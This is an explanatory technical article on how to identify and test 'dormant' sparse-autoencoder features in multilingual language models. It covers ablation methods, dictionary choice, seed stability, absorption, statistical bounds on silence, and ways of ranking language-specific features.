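# Dormant features in sparse autoencoders of multilingual language models

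## What a dormant feature is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break up a language model's internal activity into parts that a person can understand, called *features* (or "latents"). One feature might respond to apostrophes, another to plural nouns, and another to Chinese text. Only a small fraction of features are active on any given word. A *dormant feature* stays at or near zero on ordinary text in every language tested, but becomes strongly active once a researcher removes certain other features from the model's computation.

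In a multilingual model, the obvious features to remove are those tied to one language. Suppose a unit that never responded to French text becomes active after the French features are removed. This might reveal a part of the network that ordinary text never activates, or it might equally be a side effect of the tools. Judging which requires knowing what the tools do.

### The residual stream and the autoencoder

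A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. A later layer can therefore cancel an earlier layer's output only by adding its opposite. Gemma 3 4B, the model studied most closely in *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026), has 34 layers and a stream of 2,560 numbers per token.

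Individual neurons in these networks are hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding of one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: the model represents each concept as a direction and can fit in far more concepts than it has dimensions because few are active at once. The directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere a little with one another.

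An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions from a large sample of activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried it on small models and got features that scored as more interpretable than single neurons. In the baseline form that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, the network has an encoder and a decoder:

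$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$x$ is the residual-stream vector at one token. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of one feature, and multiplying it by $x$ measures how far $x$ points in that direction. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. The number inside the brackets is the feature's *pre-activation*. ReLU turns negative pre-activations into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which gives the activation $f_i(x)$. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the decoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, which is the sum of all the $f_i(x)\,d_i$ plus an offset. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations, which pushes most of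 them to zero. In the SAEs that Qian and Scherrer used, hundreds of features are active at a time, out of tens or hundreds of thousands.

Newer SAEs replace the ReLU with a stricter rule. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets pre-activations below it to zero, and leaves those above it unchanged. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. Under any of these rules, a feature that almost activated and one that was far from activating both have an activation of zero, and only their pre-activations distinguish them.

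The reconstruction is never perfect either. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, cite a result from Cunningham and colleagues in which replacing one layer's activations in a small model with the SAE's reconstruction raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 25 to 40. The part of the activation that the SAE misses, $x - \hat{x}$, is the *reconstruction error*, and editing features cannot change it. Qian and Scherrer found a signal for English in the middle layers that behaved like a single direction when they edited the residual stream directly, but no set of SAE features reproduced its effect. Removing every feature labelled French can therefore leave some of the model's representation of French in place.

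### Features of one language and features of many

Some features are *language-specific*, which means they are active mainly on text in one language. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran parallel sentences in ten languages through several models. They found a feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B whose average activation is high on Chinese and very low on the other languages. Other features are *shared*, which means they respond to the same content in several languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained classifiers to detect grammatical gender and found that one feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages they studied that mark gender. The distinction is not sharp. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the feature that Deng and colleagues ranked second for French was also one of their top two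 for Spanish.

### Ablation

To *ablate* a component is to remove its contribution during a forward pass (one run of the model over a text) and let the rest of the model run on. For a set $S$ of SAE features at some layer, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives the operation as

$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

where $h$ is the residual stream before the edit and $\tilde{h}$ the stream that the next layer receives. The reconstruction error stays in place, as do all the features outside $S$. Deng and colleagues used a harsher version, directional ablation, which subtracts everything in $h$ that lies along $d_i$, including whatever other features happened to contribute there. The two methods can give different results for the same list of features, so a report of an ablation has to name the method as well as the list.

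In a hypothetical example, a researcher runs a model on thousands of texts in French, Spanish, Arabic and Korean and records which late-layer features never activate on any of them. The researcher then runs the model on one of the French texts again, this time subtracting its French features at a middle layer on every token. Most late-layer features activate about as strongly as before, or more weakly, but one that had never activated is now strongly active on nearly every verb.

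### The definition

Write $f_j(t)$ for the activation of feature $j$ at token $t$ in the ordinary run, and $f_j^{S}(t)$ for its activation on the same text with the set $S$ ablated. Feature $j$ is dormant if it meets two conditions:

1. $f_j(t)$ stays below a small bound $\varepsilon$ at practically every token, in every language tested.
2. $f_j^{S}(t)$ exceeds a much larger bound $\tau$ on a stated share of the same tokens.

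The difference $f_j^{S}(t) - f_j(t)$ is the feature's *reactivation*. The researcher chooses both bounds, but $\tau$ is harder to choose. For most features, one could compare the new value with the feature's usual peak, but a dormant feature has no usual peak. Under the first condition alone, it may look the same as a *dead* feature, which never activates on the evaluation corpus.

Whether a feature counts as dormant depends on more than the model, including the corpus used to test it. No corpus covers all text, and small changes in wording can change which features activate. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the features active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives. Typically, 20% to 60% of the original features were no longer active. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites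 a finding that a non-Latin language written in Latin letters activates a largely different set of features than it does in its native script. Deng and colleagues also found that a French noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly after a Spanish opening than on its own. A feature that appears dormant in clean monolingual text may therefore be active in a chat log that mixes languages or scripts.

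An SAE learns from ordinary, unedited model runs, and in the baseline design a feature that never fires gets no training signal. A dormant feature with a meaningful direction has therefore very likely fired during training on text that the test corpus lacks, though it may instead have fired early in training and stopped later. If a feature never fired, its direction is more or less its random starting value, and its reactivation would be hard to interpret.

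Whether a feature is silent depends on the dictionary as much as on the corpus. Paulo and Belrose describe the problem in the title of their 2025 paper, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) examines how an ablation carries over between SAEs with different random initializations. A feature that is silent in one dictionary may have no counterpart in another. It may also be silent only because a more specific feature activates in its place, a flaw that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found in every language-model SAE they tested.

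Whether a feature counts as dormant also depends on which features are ablated. Deng and colleagues found that in some layers, removing the top two French features together damaged the prediction of French text clearly more than the combined damage from removing each one separately. If one French feature can partly cover for another, a third feature might well stay inactive when either is removed and activate only when both are. Researchers therefore need to specify the corpus, the SAE and the ablation for a claim of dormancy to be usable.

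### Dormant or suppressed

"Dormant" describes two measurements and does not imply a cause. A dormant feature is *suppressed* only if somebody has shown that an active component keeps it off. Inactivity alone is poor evidence of suppression. Bolik and colleagues measured the pre-activations of features that switched off when they added an adjective, and read strongly negative values, as opposed to values near zero, as a sign of suppression. Among the features that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% were near zero at the noun and only a few were strongly negative. These features fire on ordinary text, so they are not dormant in the sense used here, but the result suggests that features are commonly off because nothing is activating them.

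A feature's pre-activation can be strongly negative simply because the encoder adds a large negative bias, so a negative value isn't enough to show that another part of the model is suppressing the feature. Showing suppression requires intervening on the part thought to cause it.

At least three accounts fit the constructed French example. On the first, the French features really did hold the late-layer feature down, by moving the residual stream away from its encoder direction or by driving some later component that did so. (A near relative is self-repair, where later components change their output after the ablation and partly restore the lost behaviour.)

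The second account attributes the effect to the SAE's dictionary. As Bolik and colleagues point out, a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number $k$ of features active, so a newly active feature forces another one off. Conversely, if the ablation turns off some of the $k$ active features, the features with the next-highest pre-activations become active, even though those pre-activations have not changed. Such a feature could meet both conditions of the definition without anything in the model having raised its pre-activation.

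The third explanation is that the ablation damaged the activation. Subtracting several vectors at every token can push the residual stream to values that neither the later layers nor the SAE was trained on, and the encoder's output for such input may mean very little. If so, other edits of similar size should also activate the feature, even those unrelated to French.

### The other "feature suppression"

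Wright and Sharkey use "feature suppression" for an effect of SAE training, also called *shrinkage*, in which the L1 penalty makes the activations of features too small. This is different from dormancy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate shrinkage with a single feature whose true strength is 1. Training minimises $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $f$ is the feature's activation in the SAE. The minimum is at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the activation is a half.

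*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) kept each SAE's choice of active features fixed and refitted only their strengths. In the SAE with an L1 penalty, the refit raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap, while in the TopK SAE the average strength did not change. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty is therefore likely to underestimate how strongly a feature reactivates.

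Shrinkage isn't suppression in the causal sense, because nothing inside the language model acts against the feature. But the penalty alone can still make a weak feature look inactive. An activation can't go below zero, so in the one-feature example any feature with a true strength under $\lambda/2$ gets an activation of exactly zero.

### The state of the literature

Searches to December 2026 found no direct study of dormant features in a multilingual model. In related work, Deng and colleagues ablated language-specific features and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language, and *LangFIR* (2026) reports a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B. Both studies measured the model's prediction loss, which doesn't show whether a silent feature switched on.

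*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) comes closest to the required measurement, though it studies how features in neighbouring layers relate and doesn't focus on languages. It sets one feature to zero, adds the reconstruction error back so that it can't distort the result, passes the edited stream to the next layer and records the feature values. This procedure covers most of what a search for dormant features needs. But it removes only one feature at a time, so a redundant feature can hide an effect. The published plot also shows the absolute size of the average change, so it doesn't distinguish features that switch on from those that switch off.

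## Choosing a dictionary and checking that a feature is silent in every language

The choice of dictionary matters because a feature is more likely to look dormant in a bad one. An SAE that learned almost nothing about Wolof will reconstruct the model's activations on Wolof text from general-purpose features and leave the rest in the reconstruction error. A feature's silence on that text is then weak evidence about the language model.

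### English-only and multilingual dictionaries

Most SAEs learn from English-only data, according to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026). The paper argues that this leaves features for other languages weak or missing, because an SAE has a limited number of features and those for patterns common in English come to dominate.

To test the effect of the training data, the team trained pairs of JumpReLU SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One SAE in each pair learned from English and the other from multilingual text, with the same architecture and settings and 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The team then used each SAE to *steer* the model towards output in a chosen language, using the difference between the average feature activations on that language and on the other 20 languages. On Gemma, the multilingual SAEs beat the English-only ones on every reported measure, in both translation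 and summarisation. On Llama, the gains in output quality were smaller, and the multilingual SAEs were only competitive with the English-only ones at producing the right language.

That is a decent reason to prefer a multilingual SAE, but it's indirect evidence here. Steering averages over many features at once, so better steering doesn't show how many rare language features the English-only dictionary lacks.

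Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes a set of SAEs with broader language coverage. Tiny Aya is a 3.35-billion-parameter model for more than 70 languages, released in four regional variants. The SAEs have 16,384 features each and were trained on activations from layer 28 of 36, using a balanced sample of web text in 61 languages. The SAE for the Global variant explains 95% of the variance in the activations, and only 0.1% of its features are dead.

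The team ran about 1,000 parallel sentences per language through the model and sorted the features by where they fired. They classed 12,504 (76%) as universal, 975 as tied to one script, 226 (1.4%) as tied to one language, and 2,640 as mixed. That leaves 39 of the dictionary's 16,384 features unclassified. If these are the features that never fired in any of the 61 languages, a search for dormant features at this layer would start with only those 39 and any others that fired just a handful of times.

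Even this dictionary's training data left out Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu, so a feature's silence on Zulu text would prove very little. Each variant also covers only one layer, at one width and with one training seed.

The number of features a token activates varies widely among the languages the dictionary does cover. An average Irish token activates about 645, a Welsh one 398, an English one 143 and a Gujarati one 90. This distorted the team's first count of language-specific features, which included any feature with at least 60% of its activations in one language. Of the 941 features counted, 752 were specific to Irish. After the team gave every language an equal share of activations, Irish still had 93 of 226.

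The same imbalance affects a test of silence. A thousand Irish tokens produce about seven times as many activations as a thousand Gujarati tokens, so equal numbers of tokens don't give features equal chances to fire. The cause is unknown. It doesn't seem to be the way the tokenizer splits words, since the number of active features was slightly lower in languages with more fragmented text (a rank correlation of −0.16). However, counting per character instead of per token changes the order of the languages and moves Gujarati from last place towards the middle.

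### Stability across training seeds

A feature may also appear in only one training run of the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, identical except for their random initialization. For each feature in one SAE, they checked whether each of the other SAEs had a feature with nearly the same decoder direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

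Unstable features tend to fire rarely, on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable features. They also tend to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions. The harm was much smaller than from removing stable features, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for the difference in frequency.

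This trend suggests a problem for dormant features, which are rarer still. It may not hold for them, since going from 0.18% of tokens to almost none is an extrapolation, and GPT-2 is a small, mostly English model. Even so, a candidate that appears in only one SAE deserves little trust.

The share of unstable features depends on the type of SAE. In the same layer of GPT-2, it was below 1% for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, but these explained less of the variance (83% to 86%, against 89% for the main TopK SAE). JumpReLU SAEs had 3% to 5% unstable features, and the densest of them explained 90% of the variance. In TopK SAEs, the unstable share rose with $k$, from 5% at $k = 32$ to 12% at $k = 80$. It levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens in the main TopK setup, so more data didn't solve the problem. A JumpReLU SAE therefore looks like the best compromise for this kind of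 search. Its threshold also stays fixed during an ablation, unlike the cut-off in a TopK SAE.

A feature that doesn't reappear when an SAE is trained with another seed may still reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable features fill a smaller region of activation space than those of stable features, and that this region recurs across seeds even when the individual directions don't. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single two-dimensional plane. SAEs found the other 80 nearly every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE covered the plane with different directions. If a dormant feature has no match in a second SAE, it is still worth checking whether ablating it moves the activation within the region that recurs across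 seeds.

A plausible description of a feature does not replace these checks. Even SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can score highly on automatic interpretation, though most of their features do not reappear across seeds.

Matching the decoder directions is not enough either, because two features can point the same way and fire on different tokens. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested this on image encoders by removing a feature and, separately, its match from another seed. The second removal nearly reproduced the effect of the first for between 12% and 70% of pairs, depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the SAE. The paper measures the disagreement between what the two features add to the edited layer as

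$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between their activations across all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. A value of zero means that they add exactly the same thing, and the paper's limit for a good match is 0.25. At the usual cut-off of $c = 0.7$, the smallest possible value is $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, even if the two features fire on exactly the same tokens. The usual cut-off is thus much too loose to show that two features are interchangeable.

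Two dormant features have zero activation on ordinary text, so $\rho$ is undefined there. They can only be compared on the ablated run, where they should activate at the same tokens.

### Massive activations

Transformers tend to produce a few extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream, mostly at particular tokens such as the first one in a text. These *massive activations* can distort both the choice of features to ablate and the usual measure of SAE quality. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

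An SAE can reproduce the first principal component (PC1) with one feature that points along it, or with dozens that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. TopK training doesn't favor the simpler solution, and each seed produces a different combination. These features then rank highest when researchers sort features by how much removing each one raises the model's prediction loss. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 44 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

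Removing one of these features also breaks the cancellation. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. Ablating a set that includes such features would therefore leave uncancelled contributions in the residual stream, which could activate a silent feature later in the model for reasons unrelated to language.

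Explained variance is also a misleading measure of SAE quality when the first principal component (PC1) dominates the total. If PC1 holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the unexplained share of the total. In GPT-2, $w$ is 0.97, so the factor is about 33, and an SAE that explains 99.6% of the total variance leaves roughly 13% of the rest unexplained. In Qwen 2.5 7B, SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total left 33% of the rest unexplained.

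The more thorough of two fixes is to remove PC1 from the activations before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, dropping every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01 from the ranking is enough. This removes 1–4% of the features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 then have a match.

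How much this matters depends on the model and the SAE. The two Gemma 2 models didn't have the ranking problem. Among public dictionaries, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope have nearly the same total error as error outside PC1. The error outside PC1 is about twice the total in Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 times the total in Qwen Scope when tokens with extreme values are included. Leaving out the first token of each text is an easy precaution, but it doesn't always work. It cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

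### Why a feature can be silent

With a dictionary chosen, the next job is to find features that don't fire and work out why.

| Reason for the silence | Test |
|---|---|
| The feature is dead | Check how often it fired late in SAE training, or run the SAE on a sample of its own training data |
| It is rare | Run more text and report an upper limit on how often it fires |
| It responds to a language missing from the corpus | Add every language in the SAE's training data, along with mixed-language and romanized text |
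| A more specific feature fires in its place | Train a classifier for the concept and look for tokens where the classifier is positive and the feature is zero |
| Its pre-activation is just below the threshold | Record the highest pre-activation it reaches and compare it with the threshold |
| Its pre-activation is strongly negative | Record the pre-activation without the encoder's constant offset, then intervene on the suspected cause |

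Leaving a language out of the test text is an easy mistake. Without Irish text, for example, the 93 Tiny Aya features tied to Irish would look much closer to dormant than they are.

Dead features are hard to define. Gerasimov and colleagues marked a feature as dead during training if it hadn't fired for more than 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens. A feature that fires three times per million tokens has about a 60% chance of not firing in that many tokens, so a rule like this will often count a very rare feature as dead.

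Their training method added a term to the loss that trained the dead features to reconstruct whatever the active features had missed. A silent feature in an SAE trained this way can therefore have a meaningful direction even if it has hardly ever fired normally, and that direction may point towards content that the rest of the dictionary handles badly.

### How much text is enough

Suppose a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens and the tokens are independent. The chance of seeing no activation in $n$ tokens is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

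$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a feature is silent on $n$ tokens, one can be 95% confident that its overall firing rate is at most about $3/n$. For a million tokens, this limit is 3 in a million. For 30,000 tokens, or about 1,000 sentences of 30 tokens each, it is 1 in 10,000.

A feature that fires on three tokens in a million would fire 3,000 times in a billion training tokens, the amount Gerasimov and colleagues typically used. That could be plenty to learn a real direction from.

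The limit has to hold for each language separately. With 30,000 tokens in each of 61 languages, the pooled sample has 1.83 million tokens and gives an upper limit of about 1.6 in a million tokens. A feature that fires on 1 in 10,000 Irish tokens and on no tokens in other languages has that same average rate, so the pooled figure would hide it.

Testing many features at once weakens the guarantee too. Among 16,384 features, some that fire at about the limiting rate will be silent by chance. To be 95% confident about all of them together, we have to replace the 3 in the formula with $\ln(16{,}384/0.05)$, or about 12.7. A feature that is silent on a million tokens could then still fire up to about 13 times per million.

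The larger problem is that tokens aren't independent. A feature for chess will fire repeatedly in an article about chess and never in the articles around it. Suppose a corpus of a million tokens consists of 1,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each, and a feature either fires throughout an article or not at all. The corpus then amounts to only 1,000 observations. If the feature never fires, a researcher can conclude only that it is absent from all but about 3 in 1,000 articles, a much weaker claim than 3 in a million tokens. Researchers should therefore use many short documents rather than a few long ones, and report the number of documents as well as the number of tokens.

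### Absorption

Running more text won't activate a silent feature if another feature fires in its place. *A is for Absorption* attributes this to SAEs being trained to use as few active features as possible. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation on the word "short" is $u + v$, since the word always starts with S. An SAE with one feature for each direction activates both at 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 2. An SAE whose "short" feature has the decoder direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ activates only that feature, at $\sqrt{2}$, which gives a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. The "starts with S" feature learns to fire on words that start with S, except "short".

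Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When the researchers changed the data so that one feature occurred only with another, absorption appeared only in that pair.

They also found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. A feature in layer 3 detects words that start with S quite well, but it is silent on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature has only about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. Once the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the "short" feature, removing that feature had no significant effect.

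Something similar could happen with languages. A general feature for plural nouns might be silent on French because a French plural feature already represents both plurality and French. The effect of ablation then depends on what the researcher removes. In the example above, subtracting the "short" feature removes both $u$ and $v$, leaving nothing to activate the general feature in that layer. But an edit that removes only $v$ leaves $u$ behind, so the "starts with S" feature fires. This would look like a reactivation, even though the model had represented "starts with S" all along.

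Absorption could make a feature dormant only if more specific features fired in its place in every language tested. That seems unlikely for a useful general feature, since keeping a feature that never fires has little benefit for an SAE. Absorption more plausibly explains a feature that is silent in one or two languages.

### Just below the threshold or far below it

The adjective experiment by Bolik and colleagues is a useful template for measuring how close a silent feature came to firing. They built 200 sequences of phrases, each starting from a noun in a fixed sentence ("This is a shovel") and adding up to five adjectives, and tested them with SAEs for Gemma 3 models of several sizes, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The noun lost a larger share of its original features as they added adjectives, and often in later layers too.

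For each lost feature, they compared the pre-activation with a bound $\theta$, calling values between $-\theta$ and $\theta$ near zero and values below $-\theta$ negative. The bound was the feature's own learned threshold for JumpReLU SAEs and 0.1 for the others. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, the values on the noun itself were mostly near zero, but across the whole phrase 10% to 20% of the lost features that had been active in earlier layers had negative values. Those that had not been active earlier followed no simple pattern.

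To find out which features had been active earlier, the researchers applied each layer's SAE to the residual stream at all preceding layers. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at some earlier point, usually on the noun itself. A feature that is silent in layer 20 may therefore correspond to a direction that the model uses in layer 12 but no longer uses by layer 20. The same check on earlier layers would keep such a feature from being mistaken for one the model doesn't use.

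Absorption doesn't appear to explain most of the losses, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, lost features in much the same way as the other types. But the experiment covered only short English phrases, so results may differ for longer texts and other languages.

### Weaker activations in less-resourced languages

A feature can also miss its threshold because activations are lower in some languages. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (Sin, Huseynov and Zhang, 2025) compared feature activations in Gemma 2 2B across ten languages. In layer 6, where the gap was largest, average activations for languages with less training data (Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi) were 26% lower than for high-resource languages. In layer 25 they were 20% lower.

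Part of that gap may come from the method. The researchers took the short English phrases that activated each feature most strongly and machine-translated them into the other nine languages. A feature will tend to look strongest in the language that supplied its best examples. The researchers also warn that translation errors, particularly in the less-resourced languages, may have skewed the comparison. The Tiny Aya results, which are counts of active features rather than measurements of their strength, don't follow the same pattern. Yoruba and Malagasy had more active features per token (about 218) than English did, while Hindi had fewer (103).

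Still, even a modest gap can look like suppression. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.0. On an English sentence its pre-activation is 1.2, so it fires. On the Marathi translation the pre-activation is 20% lower, at 0.96, so the activation is zero. A researcher suspects that Marathi features are suppressing it and removes them. The pre-activation rises to 1.01, and the activation jumps from 0 to 1.01. This looks like the release of a suppressed feature, but the pre-activation rose by only 0.05, and almost any small disturbance could have had the same effect.

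## Choosing which language features to ablate

With a list of silent features to watch, researchers next choose which active features to remove. For French, this means picking out the features that represent French from a dictionary of 16,000 or more. At least four published methods do this, and they can give quite different lists. An ablation that misses most of the French features may be too weak to reactivate any silent ones, while one that also removes features for punctuation or plurals may cause reactivations unrelated to French.

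### Average activation

Deng and colleagues rank features by a *monolinguality score*. They average the activation of feature $s$ over the tokens of language $L$, which gives $\mu_s^L$, and subtract the average of the same figure for the other languages:

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L}\mu_s^I$$

$K$ is the number of languages. A feature that averages 6 on French and 0.5 on every other language scores 5.5 for French. The team calculated the scores from 100 sentences in each of ten languages, using FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in about 200 languages. The formula can also be applied to texts that differ between languages, but then a feature for football could score highly for Korean because the Korean texts came from the sports pages.

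For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest, and the team concluded that the top feature is usually enough to capture the language. For some languages, the second-ranked feature also scored highly.

The score has two weaknesses. It measures an absolute difference, so a feature that is strong everywhere and somewhat stronger on French can outrank a weak feature that fires on French alone. It also falls very little when a feature responds to one related language too. Suppose a feature averages $a$ on both French and Spanish and zero on eight other languages. Its French score is $a - a/9$, so the response to Spanish lowers it by only a ninth. This probably helps explain the feature that counted as both French and Spanish in several layers of Gemma 2 2B.

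### How often a feature fires

A second approach ignores the strength of the activation and counts how often the feature fires. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, call their version SAE-LAPE, after the "language activation probability entropy" that earlier researchers used for single neurons. Let $p_j^k$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which feature $j$ is active. Dividing each share by the sum over all languages gives a distribution $q_j^k$, and its entropy is

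$$H_j = -\sum_k q_j^k \ln q_j^k$$

The entropy is zero if the feature fires in only one language. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the feature fires equally often in all of them. For the 15 languages in the study, the maximum is about 2.71.

Ranking features by entropy alone would work poorly, because a feature that fires on a single token in the whole corpus has an entropy of zero, the best possible value. To avoid this, the original method for neurons required an activation probability above the 95th percentile. That percentile was 0.505 in Llama 2 70B but 0.0007 among the SAE features, so the same rule would have excluded almost nothing. Andrylie and colleagues instead kept only features that fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in at least one language. They then assigned each feature to every language in which it fires at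 least half as often as in its best language, and called a feature language-specific if it was assigned to only one.

The method needs more text than the monolinguality score does. The team used 1,000 to 3,000 examples per language, or roughly 40,000 to 120,000 tokens. They selected 540 of about two million features across the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Their SAEs decompose the output of each layer's feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), so an ablation has to subtract the features from that output, not from the residual stream.

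The half-as-often rule can admit features that fire often in every language. A feature that fires on 80% of French tokens and 39% of tokens in each of the other 14 languages would count as a French feature, although its entropy is 2.68, almost the maximum. Setting an upper limit on entropy as well would be safer.

Counting also misses strong but infrequent responses to other languages. One feature classed as Japanese was strongly active on Bulgarian word parts, and one classed as Turkish also responded to verb endings in Romance languages. Some of the selected features seem to be more about a country than its language. The texts that most strongly activated two Korean features were about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. Removing such a feature may remove knowledge about Korea without affecting the grammar.

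### An example in which the two methods disagree

This example uses three hypothetical features, with invented numbers, in a model tested on French, Spanish and Korean. Each feature fires in nearly every French sentence.

| Feature | Share of tokens on which it fires (French, Spanish, Korean) | Average activation (French, Spanish, Korean) | Monolinguality score for French | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
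| A | 60%, 50%, 40% | 6.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 4.5 | 1.09 |
| B | 30%, 2%, 2% | 1.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.44 |
| C | 40%, 40%, 0% | 4.0, 4.0, 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.69 |

The monolinguality score ranks the features A, C, B. Entropy, where lower is better, ranks them B, C, A. Feature A has a monolinguality score of $6.0 - (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 4.5$, but its entropy is close to the maximum for three languages, $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Under the rule Andrylie and colleagues used, only B is specific to French.

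Both orders have drawbacks. Removing A changes French text the most, but A evidently represents something that Spanish and Korean text also contain. If a silent feature then switches on, losing that shared content might be the cause. Removing B is a more specific test of French, but the edit is small and may leave most of the model's representation of French intact. A researcher who uses both methods and gets the same reactivation from removing A and removing B has better evidence than either list alone provides.

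### Translated pairs and the reference language

A third method compares the target language only with English. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, took 1,000 English sentences and their translations for each of four languages: Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of a sentence, then over sentences, and took the difference:

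$$\Delta_j = \mu_j^{L} - \mu_j^{\mathrm{English}}$$

They kept the three features with the largest absolute difference in each layer. The pairing keeps the content the same on both sides, but it doesn't enter the calculation, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

The team also tried a version that uses only the last token of each sentence. That token is often a punctuation mark, so this version could easily pick a feature for the Chinese full stop.

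Ranking features by the absolute difference causes trouble for ablation because it can select features with large negative differences. Steering can use these features, since suppressing an English feature may help the model produce Chinese. But such a feature is active on English and nearly inactive on Chinese, so subtracting its contribution from Chinese text removes almost nothing, and it takes up one of the three places on the list. Directional ablation is worse, because it would still remove other features' contributions along that feature's direction. For ablation, researchers should rank by the signed difference and keep only features with positive differences.

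Using English as the only point of comparison is also risky. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) compared each target language first with English and then with the average of all the other languages, the reference Deng and colleagues use. They used 500 groups of parallel sentences to choose three features in the last layer of Gemma 3 12B, and strengthened them while the model answered multiple-choice questions.

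| Benchmark | No steering | English as reference | Average of other languages as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 45.6% | 48.6% | 49.8% |
| PAWS-X (do two sentences mean the same?) | 54.8% | 63.4% | 62.6% |

English was again the better reference on a third benchmark, XCOPA, which tests reasoning about cause and effect. On all three benchmarks, both references gave higher accuracy than no steering, and the differences between the two references were small.

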